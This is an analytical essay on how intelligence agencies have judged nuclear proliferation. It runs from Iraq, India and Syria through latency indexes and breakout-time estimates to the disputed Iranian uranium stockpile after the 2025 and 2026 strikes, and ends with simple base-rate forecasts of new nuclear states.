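| Bollfrass | US, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina | Clear overestimates a minority |

An article for Good Authority, a political science website, points out that the record since the Second World War includes both exaggerated alarms and surprise discoveries. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* scores American judgements country by country and finds that 75.3% were correct when checked against Bleek's list of which states pursued weapons. The share correct was 48.9% for 1957 and 1958, and 82.7% for 1960 to 1966.

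These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measure different things. Montgomery and Mount start with countries that tried to get the bomb and ask how far along American analysts thought they were. An agency can exaggerate a programme's speed and still miss the decision to test, so the same country can provide evidence of both exaggeration and complacency. The 75.3% figure is probably also partly due to the low base rate, since an analyst who always answered "no" would usually be right but would miss every programme that mattered. The record doesn't support a general rule that agencies exaggerate, or one that they are complacent.

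### Iraq, underestimated and then overestimated

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq had declared. Western agencies knew that Iraq was buying parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that most modern enrichment plants use, and inferred that it had a weapons programme still some years from producing a weapon. They didn't know that Iraq was also building calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned as inefficient. Analysts had assumed that a country seeking a bomb would choose a modern method.

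In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The target list had included two nuclear sites when the Gulf War bombing began, according to a survey commissioned by the US Air Force. Inspectors eventually found more than 20.

The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 made the opposite error. UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, so analysts relied on old reports, satellite pictures, Iraqi purchases and a few human sources. One source, an Iraqi code-named Curveball, invented most of the evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence handled him, and American analysts had not been able to question him. The agencies agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also judged that it had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably build a bomb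 between 2007 and 2009. After the invasion, American investigators found neither stockpiles nor a revived nuclear programme.

The nuclear judgement depended heavily on a shipment of high-strength aluminium tubes that the United States and its partners had intercepted in Jordan in 2001. All the agencies knew the tubes' dimensions and alloy, but they disagreed about their purpose:

- CIA analysts thought that the tubes were for centrifuges, and cited their tight tolerances, their high price and Iraq's efforts to hide the purchase.
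- Department of Energy specialists, who knew the most about centrifuges, thought that the tubes fitted the job poorly and were more likely to be casings for artillery rockets. Iraq had already made rockets from tubes of the same alloy and diameter.
- Army specialists in conventional weapons wrongly advised that the tubes were a poor match for rockets, which removed the main innocent explanation.
- The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Energy specialists and found no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme.

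The Department of Energy nevertheless agreed with the majority that the programme was under way, because it found other evidence convincing. It was wrong about the programme even though its experts had judged the tubes correctly. The dissent by the State Department's intelligence bureau came closest to the truth. The bureau called the nuclear evidence inadequate but did not claim that Iraq had no banned weapons.

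More fundamentally, analysts assumed that Iraq was evasive because it had something to hide. Bollfrass thinks Saddam Hussein's deliberate ambiguity, meant to deter Iran, most likely influenced the American assessments. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that analysts had in effect required proof that Iraq had disarmed, and had explained away the lack of evidence for weapons as successful concealment.

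### India surprises Washington twice

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, surprised agencies that had been watching its programme for over a decade. Days after China's test of October 1964, US agencies saw a better than even chance that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years, and thought it could have about a dozen by 1970. India took two decades longer to build that many. In 1969 British intelligence judged that India was unlikely to start a weapons programme in the next five years, and promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric test. India's test was underground and came a little over five years after one of the 1969 reports, so the judgement was literally defensible, but it would not have helped ministers prepare for the test.

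By August 1972 American analysts were closer to the truth. They gave roughly even odds that India would test a nuclear device within several years and call it peaceful, and they estimated that a test could come a few days to a year after a decision to hold one. Their attention then shifted to other matters.

American, British and West German analysts all wrongly believed that India's agreements with its suppliers would stop it from using safeguarded foreign technology for a nuclear explosion. India took the plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, after openly arguing that an underground "peaceful" explosion would not break its promises. British analysts had written that India might evade the safeguards on its Canadian reactors, but removed the sentence before sharing the assessment with allied agencies. The official American inquiry found that analysts had paid little attention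 to the few relevant reports, and that each group of intelligence collectors had assumed another was mainly responsible for finding evidence of India's intentions.

India surprised the agencies again when it tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998. In late 1995 US satellites had spotted test preparations at the Pokhran desert site, and Washington had pressed India to stop. Indian scientists learned from that confrontation what the satellites could see, so in 1998 they worked largely at night, hid their equipment and timed activity around satellite passes.

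The political evidence was much easier to find. The Bharatiya Janata Party had campaigned on a promise to exercise India's nuclear option, and it took office that March. Indian officials gave the Americans the impression that no test was imminent. An inquiry led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah concluded that American officials had assumed the new government would weigh the costs of a test as they would, and so would not keep its promise. Better pictures might have helped, but the party's manifesto was already a good reason to look harder.

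### Programmes that stayed hidden

Syria began building a reactor near al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite pictures but couldn't tell what it was, partly because the Syrians had disguised its shape with false walls and a false roof. In spring 2007 Israel gave Washington photographs taken inside the building. They showed a reactor much like the one that produces North Korea's plutonium, and officials already knew of contacts between Syrian and North Korean nuclear specialists. Syria had obtained the design and much of the help from abroad, whereas analysts watching for a home-grown programme would have expected years of purchases, training and smaller facilities.

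American agencies then had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant to extract plutonium and no work on a warhead. George W. Bush later wrote that he refused Israel's request for the United States to bomb the site because of the second judgement. Israel destroyed it in September 2007.

In this case, "low confidence" meant that the agencies had little direct evidence of weapons work, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that such work was unlikely. The reactor's most plausible purpose was to make plutonium for weapons, because it had no visible power lines and was badly suited to research. The agencies would have told Bush more if they had stated how likely that purpose was and described the missing evidence in a separate sentence.

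The Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger and stayed hidden for longer. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then expanded its work on them through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. American analysts suspected an accident at a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that believable because anthrax occurs in livestock.

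The treaty provided no inspectors, and satellites couldn't settle the matter because a fermenter for weapons looks much like one for vaccines. Western governments suspected a violation but badly underestimated its size until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and described the network he had worked in, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1994, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier thought the meat explanation plausible, showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

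Two assumptions had made a programme of that size hard to imagine. One was that Moscow would not commit huge violations of a treaty it had helped to launch. The other was that biological weapons had little military value, a view that had contributed to the American decision to give them up in 1969.

### Why agencies with the same reports disagree

Analysts can read a report the same way and still reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs. Suppose two analysts agree that a purchase is twice as likely if a country has a weapons programme as if it doesn't. The first started with an 80% probability of a programme, or odds of four to one. The purchase doubles those odds to eight to one, or 89%. The second started at 20%, or odds of one to four, and the same purchase raises her estimate to only 33%. On the directive's scale, the first should now write "very likely"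 and the second "unlikely". They would do better to compare their starting estimates than to argue about the purchase.

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb differed widely. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that at the end of the Second World War the intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most probable date. Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted it would take 20 years. He had helped run the secret effort, which Lavoy dates to 1944, to buy up the world's uranium, and he expected a shortage to hold the Soviets back. President Truman thought the Soviets would never build a bomb, but they tested one in August 1949.

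Historians have also disagreed about why this failure happened. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises Vince Houghton's argument that the United States had judged Germany's wartime programme well because Groves controlled all the intelligence work on it, while the later effort against the Soviet Union lacked such control. The alternative explanation is that information about Germany was easier to get. The two explanations lead to different remedies, since a reorganisation can't make up for missing sources.

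Agencies also give technical and political evidence different weight. Bollfrass finds that analysts usually described a country's current capabilities accurately, and that they admitted ignorance far more often about its intentions. They mentioned elections, coups and budgets but rarely studied them as rigorously as reactors or foreign threats. More raw intelligence about intentions did not reliably improve the assessments. American analysts tended to explain nuclear decisions by military rivalry, perhaps because they were thinking of their own country's contest with the Soviet Union. Before 1974 this habit made them worry too little about India, because they were waiting for a Chinese threat or a Pakistani bomb programme to provoke it into seeking a bomb.

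Agencies often overcorrect after a mistake. This is understandable, but an error about one country is weak evidence about another. After India's 1974 test, American analysts portrayed India as keener on an arsenal than it was. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) shows that in 1966 the agencies thought international safeguards would probably detect any significant diversion of nuclear material, and that they became much more pessimistic after the test. The Silberman–Robb commission found that missing Iraq's calutrons before 1991 made analysts readier to assume the worst about Iraq in 2002. The low confidence over Syria in 2007 may in turn reflect embarrassment over Iraq.

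Pressure from policymakers is the most disputed cause of error. Montgomery finds that estimates of North Korea closely followed policy. Political pressure could explain this, but new evidence could also have changed both the estimates and the policy. In the late 1990s, there were signs that Pakistan had passed centrifuge technology to North Korea. Yusuf found no sign that agencies adjusted their forecasts to suit the administration in power. The Silberman–Robb commission found no case in which political pressure had changed a judgement on Iraq's weapons, but concluded that analysts had worked in a climate that discouraged doubt. An analyst who expects senior officials to reject a conclusion may demand more evidence for it even if nobody tells them to, and inquiries that ask witnesses whether someone pressed them to change a text will miss this.

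Pressure can also affect what happens to an estimate after the analysts finish it. In the public paper it released in October 2002, the CIA mentioned only that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, without saying that these included the government's own centrifuge experts.

### The successes that nobody investigates

Defenders of the agencies object that this record comes mostly from failures, because governments hold inquiries after a surprise or a mistaken war but rarely after a correct estimate. *Estimative Intelligence* (Ford 1993), a history by a former CIA officer, describes many American estimates as accurate and influential, and others as wrong, ignored or too vague to use. Agencies may also keep a success secret because disclosing it can compromise their sources, as happened when the Americans showed India what their satellites had seen.

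Libya is the best-documented intelligence success. American and British agencies had penetrated A. Q. Khan's smuggling network and identified its suppliers, and they learned that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia to Libya. In October 2003 they had the ship diverted to Italy. Libya had already begun secret talks about its weapons that March, but the seizure made it hard for Libyan officials to deny what they had been buying. Qaddafi's decision that December to give up the programme also followed years of sanctions and the invasion of Iraq, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

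Yet by Montgomery's count, Libya is also one of the nine countries whose nuclear capabilities the United States overestimated. Both verdicts can be right, because the agencies tracked what Libya was buying but Libya could do little with it. Inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing cases. Montgomery argues that foreign help often harms a weapons programme more than it helps, partly because the parts are so poor.

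## Physical signs of a weapons capability, and the dispute over Iran

A nuclear weapons programme leaves physical traces, because the plants that make its material use electricity, give off heat and need parts that somebody has to buy. Analysts look mainly for the six kinds of evidence below, all of which can have innocent explanations.

| Evidence | Why it worries analysts | Innocent explanations |
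|---|---|---|
| Stocks of highly enriched uranium or plutonium | A nuclear weapon needs one or the other | Reactor fuel, a bargaining chip, the remains of an abandoned programme |
| Plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium | They can make weapons material | They also make or recycle reactor fuel |
| Purchases of unusual parts and metals | A secret plant needs them | Aerospace, oil and conventional arms firms buy them too |
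| Tunnels, guards and new buildings | They can conceal weapons work | Governments also protect civilian sites from attack |
| Physicists, metallurgists and explosives experts | A weapons team needs them | Universities, hospitals, mines and ordinary arms factories employ them |
| Tests of possible weapon components | They bring a design closer to use | Some resemble research on conventional explosives |

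Even a large stock of material can be harmless. South Africa still held 450 to 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under IAEA inspection in 2002, about a decade after it dismantled its bombs, according to Sagan's *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010). Uranium enriched to 20% has a civilian use in Iran as fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The civilian explanation is much weaker at 60%, a level that no other Non-Proliferation Treaty member without nuclear weapons has produced and stockpiled. Iran may still want this material to trade away in negotiations, which would be neither a civilian purpose nor a decision to build a bomb.

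Purchases are more informative when somebody can examine the goods. North Korea bought aluminium tubes similar to those that misled American analysts about Iraq, but the samples it later gave the US government carried traces of highly enriched uranium.

### New ways to hide a programme and to find one

Governments worry that newer technologies will make these traces easier to hide. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* examines 3D printing, artificial intelligence and remote sensing, which includes satellites and drones. He expects their net effect over time to be small. A new technology helps a weapons programme only if the state can get it, use it and fit it into the work already under way. Other states also usually react. Many programmes stall because they have the plans but lack the practical skill that engineers learn by doing and can't easily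 write down.

Montgomery's main evidence is A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which seems to have sped up the spread of nuclear weapons less than most people would expect. Khan stole incomplete plans for a centrifuge that its European designers had already abandoned. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to develop its eventual design, compared with an average of two for simpler machines that countries developed themselves. Khan's customers then bought the same parts from the same suppliers, so Western agencies that recognised one shipment could look for others. North Korea did better with the technology, but its first test used plutonium, so the network did not bring that test forward much.

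The comparison of six years with two may make this argument look stronger than it is, since countries that managed without help may have had better engineers to begin with. A slow program can also still make substantial progress. Iran also started with Khan's technology, and by 2025 it had the stockpile that is now in dispute.

Montgomery finds effects in both directions for each of the newer technologies:

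- 3D printing could help a state make parts without importing them and leave less waste for inspectors to find. But a building full of printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as any other, and the state might have to order special metal powders that suppliers could report.
- AI could speed up the design of centrifuge parts or help analysts find the factories that make them. In one trial, a machine-learning system searched news articles for weapons activity and missed known cases. Governments could also use AI to fake evidence.
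- Satellites have let private analysts find North Korean launch sites and Chinese missile fields. The published pictures also teach governments what outsiders can see.

The machine learning trial dates from 2021, so it is poor evidence about current AI systems. Montgomery's case is stronger for 3D printing, because a state with a printer still has to obtain nuclear material. He cites a 2017 study that found no evidence that 3D printing had raised the risk of any state or group acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

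### Latency, or who could build a bomb

A state has nuclear latency if it has the technical means to build a nuclear weapon but has not built one. Sagan treats latency as a question of how quickly a government could develop a weapon if it chose to. Estimates vary enormously because people disagree about which technical means count.

In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries had the know-how to make nuclear weapons, and that their intentions would be the main safeguard if they also had the material. A year later Greenpeace cited him for the claim that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons within several months. This claim omitted his condition about the material, which most of those countries had no plant to produce.

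Scholars have made a similar mistake with more elaborate methods. In 1984 the political scientist Stephen Meyer scored countries on indicators such as steel production, electricity and chemical industry, and counted 34 as able to make nuclear weapons in 1982. He could not measure expertise, so he treated three years of running a research reactor as a sign that a country had nuclear engineers, and car and radio factories as a sign that it had explosives and electronics specialists. Richard Stoll later updated the count for 1992 and got 48, partly because he assumed that any country could buy uranium.

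Stoll's method classified North Korea as unable to build a weapon in 1992. North Korea had already removed plutonium-bearing fuel from its reactor by then, according to IAEA findings that Sagan cites and Hymans doubts. Jo and Gartzke's dataset is harder to defend. For 2001, it gave North Korea a lower capability than Trinidad and Tobago, which had no research reactor. North Korea was by then known to have separated plutonium, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

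Sagan thinks such indexes measure a country's ability to run a long weapons programme without outside help. A country with little industry but some plutonium may be much closer to a bomb than a rich one with neither plutonium nor highly enriched uranium. This matters for policy because Hymans used Stoll's count to argue that controls on nuclear exports were losing their value, since so many countries could already build a bomb. If the real barrier is getting the material, those controls may still work. Sagan's criticism does not undermine Hymans's other observation, though, because several countries that could make the material have never tried to build a weapon.

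In 2015, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset that measures latency more directly. It records the plants countries had between 1939 and 2012 for enriching uranium or reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. This avoids counting car factories, but it has limits. A laboratory that handles a few grams gives a country far less latency than an industrial plant, and a secret plant can enter the data only after someone discovers it. The dataset also can't show whether a government wants a weapon.

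### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time between a decision to build a weapon and a stated milestone, such as having enough material for one. Officials often leave out the milestone, which makes estimates for Iran seem to conflict when they don't.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Milestone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Obama administration | Enough material for one weapon | 2 to 3 months |
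| 2015, under the nuclear deal | Obama administration | Enough material for one weapon | About a year |
| 10 June 2025 | US Central Command | 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium | About a week |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu | A weapon | A few months to a year |
| 17 June 2025 | US intelligence, according to press reports | A weapon that Iran could deliver to its target | Up to three years |

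The three estimates from June 2025 could all have been right. Iran might have had enough weapons-grade uranium in a week, a crude device some months later and a deliverable weapon after two more years. The one-year estimate from 2015 covered only the time to produce the material, unlike Netanyahu's one-year estimate from 2025. Anyone who overlooked that difference would conclude that Iran had made no progress in a decade.

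All these estimates measure time from a decision that the government may never make. They usually assume that the equipment works and that the government doesn't mind being caught. In practice it would mind, so other governments' time to react is the breakout time minus the time they need to notice. If a state needs a week to make the material and inspectors notice after two days, other governments have five days. If it needs nine months at a secret site that nobody finds until the eighth month, they have about one month, and if nobody finds the site, they have no warning. A longer breakout time is therefore less reassuring when the inspectors have gone.

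### What the uranium stockpile can tell a forecaster

Most public estimates for Iran start from safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The state declares what it has, and inspectors measure the material, take samples, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves it between visits. The resulting unbroken record, which inspectors call continuity of knowledge, gives forecasters a starting quantity and some warning of changes.

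The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025, when Israel's attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. The number of weapons this could supply takes two steps to work out:

- 60% of 440.9 kilograms is about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.
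- The IAEA's yardstick for one weapon is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Dividing 265 by 25 gives 10.6, or enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

JNS, a news agency, reports the same figure of ten from the IAEA. The figure is still ten if only the verified 432.9 kilograms are counted. Dividing the full 440.9 kilograms by 25 gives almost 18, but this common mistake counts uranium that isn't uranium-235.

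"Ten weapons' worth" is an estimate of material. The 25 kilograms per weapon is an approximate accounting threshold that the IAEA uses to plan inspections, and a real weapon might need more or less. The estimate assumes that all the uranium is enriched to the full 60%, that none is lost in further processing, and that Iran can still reach it. If half were buried under rubble beyond recovery, the rest would be enough for about five weapons. The estimate also leaves out Iran's larger stocks of less enriched uranium, which would take more work to bring up to weapons grade. It doesn't show whether Iran has working enrichment machines, a usable design or a missile that could carry the weapon, or whether its leader has ordered a weapon to be built.

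Some of this information had been missing for years before the bombing. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and the IAEA lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles its centrifuges. Iran also stopped following a rule that requires states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. In June 2025 the IAEA therefore had a good count of Iran's declared uranium but a poor count of the centrifuges that could enrich it, and breakout estimates needed both.

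### From the 2007 estimate to June 2025

In 2005 US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. But in their National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, they judged, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. They had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted it by mid-2007, and thought that Iran was at least keeping the option open.

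A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, related work and secret enrichment. The definition excluded the declared enrichment plant at Natanz, which was growing. Many readers concluded that the danger had passed, although the agencies also judged that Iran would probably be able to make enough material for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, accepted that Iran had stopped the program in 2003 but thought it had since resumed.

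Later evidence mostly supported the American view. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear weapons before the end of 2003, that some work had continued afterwards, and that there were no credible signs of work after 2009. Barak was partly right, since the halt was incomplete. The forecast about material was also fairly accurate. By 2013 American officials thought Iran was two to three months from having enough material for one weapon, and Iran had not built one.

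The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67%. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year and was enriching to 60% by 2021. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's uranium stockpile was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons and that Iranians were discussing a bomb more openly.

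Netanyahu gave a much more alarming account when Israel attacked on 13 June. He said Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had taken unprecedented steps in recent months towards turning it into weapons. American officials who saw Israel's evidence reportedly doubted that it showed a decision to build a bomb. Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Trump sided with Netanyahu and said Gabbard was wrong.

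Israel and its critics hardly disagreed about how much enriched uranium Iran had. Netanyahu said it was enough for nine bombs. The IAEA's figure for mid-May 2025 was 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for 9.8 weapons by the same two-step calculation. The two sides' estimates of how long Iran would need also conflicted less than they seemed to, because they used different milestones.

The serious disagreement was over intent. American analysts were looking for an order from Khamenei to build a bomb, while Israel argued from what Iranian scientists were doing. Scientists may do preparatory work that would shorten the last stage of building a bomb because their leader has decided to build one, or because he wants to be able to decide later. Evidence about the work can't easily show which. Western intelligence might also miss a secret order, so the lack of evidence for one was reassuring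 only to the extent that American agencies could expect to detect it.

### Conflicting reports of the damage

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. Within days an early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency leaked. The agency thought, with low confidence, that the attacks had set Iran back by only a few months. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, replied that new intelligence showed that several key facilities had been destroyed and that Iran would need years to rebuild them. In early July the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years. Israel's atomic energy commission put it at many years, while Grossi thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

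Part of the disagreement was about what Iran would have to recover. Rebuilding Natanz and the other large plants might well take years. If the uranium enriched to 60% and some centrifuges had survived, Iran would need far less to make one weapon, perhaps only a small hidden site. Ratcliffe and Grossi could therefore both be right, Ratcliffe about the plants and Grossi about the enrichment. The phrase "set the programme back two years" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which milestone Iran would reach two years late.

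The rest of the disagreement was about facts that nobody could check. Inspectors might have determined whether the uranium was still in place, but the IAEA stopped its work in Iran when the attacks began. It had decided to withdraw all its inspectors by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to restart inspections. The IAEA (2025) reported on 19 November that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged, but Iran still kept them out of the bombed sites. The next day the agency's board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium stocks, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

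The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. An Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. In May, after the most intense fighting had wound down, US intelligence agencies reportedly estimated that Iran would need nine to 12 months to build a weapon, the same as before the February attack.

The estimate may have stayed the same because the reported damage was not where Iran had stored its 60% uranium. According to the IAEA, the new attacks damaged entrance buildings at Natanz, a structure near the Bushehr power station and a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use. Analysts may also have had little new information with which to revise the estimate, for example if nobody had inspected the tunnels, so the unchanged estimate does not necessarily mean that the situation was stable.

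### Did the attacks make Iran want a bomb more?

In July 2026 several newspapers described a US intelligence assessment of Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, but their headlines differed greatly in strength. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reports that he seeks a warhead for a long-range missile. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, citing the *New York Times*, reports only that he is more interested in acquiring a weapon than his father was. Gulf News' *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms* (2026) describes him as less cautious. Wanting a warhead would not count as pursuit unless he had also ordered work on one.

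The assessment reportedly rests largely on intelligence from before the war, so it is weak evidence that the bombing changed Mojtaba Khamenei's mind. He may already have held these views when his father was in charge. The war could still have raised the chance of a bomb by putting him in office, as Pakistan's defeat in 1971 brought Bhutto to power. The attack that killed Ali Khamenei removed a leader who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons and, in the American agencies' judgement, had kept the weapons programme suspended for more than 20 years.

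More generally, attacks may raise intent because a government that has been bombed twice may decide that only a nuclear weapon would prevent a third attack. Conflicts Forum's *Sitrep* collects statements from November 2026 by Iranian commentators who describe the wars as turning points in military doctrine and claim that opinion on nuclear policy is shifting too. These commentators have reason to sound threatening while the United States considers another attack, so their statements are better evidence of what Iranians can now say in public than of a decision to build a weapon.

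Earlier bombings of nuclear sites were followed by different outcomes. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein turned a limited nuclear effort into a much larger secret one, including the calutrons that Western agencies later missed. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, although civil war broke out there four years later. Iran has more trained people and more material than either country had, so an attack on its buildings destroys a smaller share of what it would need to make a weapon.

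Iran's diplomacy since the second attack also suggests that it had not firmly decided to build a weapon. On 17 June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on the stockpile, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a condensed Persian version of the IAEA's November report. A final agreement was to settle what happened to the enriched uranium, and one option was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July, and later that month Iran accused the United States of suspending all its commitments. Iran may have signed to gain time, but if it was ready to dilute the material, it had not settled on using it for weapons.

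The attacks probably increased Iran's interest in a bomb, mostly by changing its leader and giving it a stronger military reason to want one. Public evidence doesn't show that they led Iran to order one built. The open discussion that Gabbard described in March 2025 came before both rounds of attacks, so some of the shift was already under way.

The attacks on Iran have clearly affected forecasting by disrupting inspections. The IAEA carried out near-daily inspections in Iran before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Iran now argues that information from inspections could help its enemies choose targets. Tehran has demanded guarantees against further attacks before it cooperates fully, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* (2026) by the Iranian news agency ABNA24. In November the US State Department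 offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran replied that the offer could tempt inspectors to spy for Washington, and IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi promised to protect confidential information.

Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites is weak evidence of a bomb programme. Iran would probably keep them out if it were secretly moving uranium towards a weapon, but it would also have reason to do so if it only feared another air strike. The refusal still breaks Iran's safeguards obligations and makes a secret programme easier to run.

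### Lost track of the uranium

Satellite pictures can show activity at a site but not how much uranium is inside, so they replace only part of what the inspectors used to provide. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite pictures showed regular traffic near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The vehicles could have been removing the material, repairing the tunnels or bringing in defences against a raid. Ynet's July article also describes Iran moving ground forces to protect a fortified nuclear site because it feared an Israeli commando attack.

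Even less is known about a second enrichment site. Iran declared a plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant. In February Iran told the agency that the plant had been "subjected to" attack but did not say whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the same tunnel network, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the IAEA does not know its exact location. If Iran had still been following the early-reporting rule it dropped in 2021, the agency should have heard about the plant when Iran decided to build it.

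In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In the agency's report of 13 November, Grossi wrote that "it is more than a year since the agency lost continuity of knowledge" of Iran's declared highly enriched uranium. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency called this a serious proliferation concern. Grossi had said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile had not moved, but this is much weaker evidence than the measurements forecasters relied on before the war.

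The agency has not found that Iran diverted uranium to weapons, but it has concluded that it can't rule this out. Most news reports still cite the 440.9-kilogram figure, which describes Iran's inventory in June 2025. Since then, Iran may have lost some of the material in the bombing, moved it or enriched it further.

IAEA inspectors still have some access to Iran. They returned to many undamaged sites in autumn 2025, and they inspected the Bushehr power station in June, September and October 2026. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) must therefore be wrong in reporting that inspectors had visited Iran only once since the June 2025 strikes. But Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, so a good inspection record there does little to establish what has happened to the uranium enriched to 60%.

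If inspectors return to Isfahan, they will have to recount the enriched uranium from the beginning and account for nearly all of it. At 60% enrichment, about 42 kilograms of uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one weapon. If less than a tenth of the old stockpile were missing, that could therefore be enough for a weapon. Iran could attribute the loss to the bombing, and inspectors might be unable to prove otherwise.

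Grossi told the agency's board on 18 November that gradual technical steps could allow inspectors to return. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* (2026) reports that the three countries responded in a joint statement that full inspections could resume only after attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible assurances that they would not recur. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said that no technical obstacle prevented access. By 24 November Trump was considering whether to resume major strikes and Netanyahu was pressing him to do so, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump administration mulls targeted killings of Iranian leaders to end war*. Iran's chief negotiator was refusing to negotiate until the United States met seven unpublished conditions.

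## Statistical models of which states seek nuclear weapons

Statistical models can cover every country at once, while satellite pictures and uranium counts are most useful for a country already under suspicion, such as Iran. Researchers look for traits that distinguish the states that sought nuclear weapons from the many that didn't. The simplest model uses only the pace of past acquisitions.

### A constant rate

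Suppose that new nuclear states appear at random but at a steady average rate. The chance of at least one more within a given period is then:

1 − exp(−rate × years)

Ten states have acquired nuclear weapons in about 81 years, a rate of roughly 0.123 a year. Over ten years, that gives 1 − exp(−1.23), or 71%. Other reasonable ways of counting the same history give very different answers:

| Acquisitions counted | Period | Chance of at least one more in ten years |
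|---|---|---|
| All ten | 81 years since 1945 | 71% |
| Nine, leaving out the United States, whose bomb started the clock | 81 years since 1945 | 67% |
| Pakistan and North Korea | A little over 35 years since 1991 | About 43% |
| North Korea alone | A little over 35 years since 1991 | About 25% |

The last two rows differ only in the date they use for Pakistan's acquisition of the bomb. Pakistan tested in 1998 but had a weapons capability in the 1980s. Changing the date cuts the forecast by almost half.

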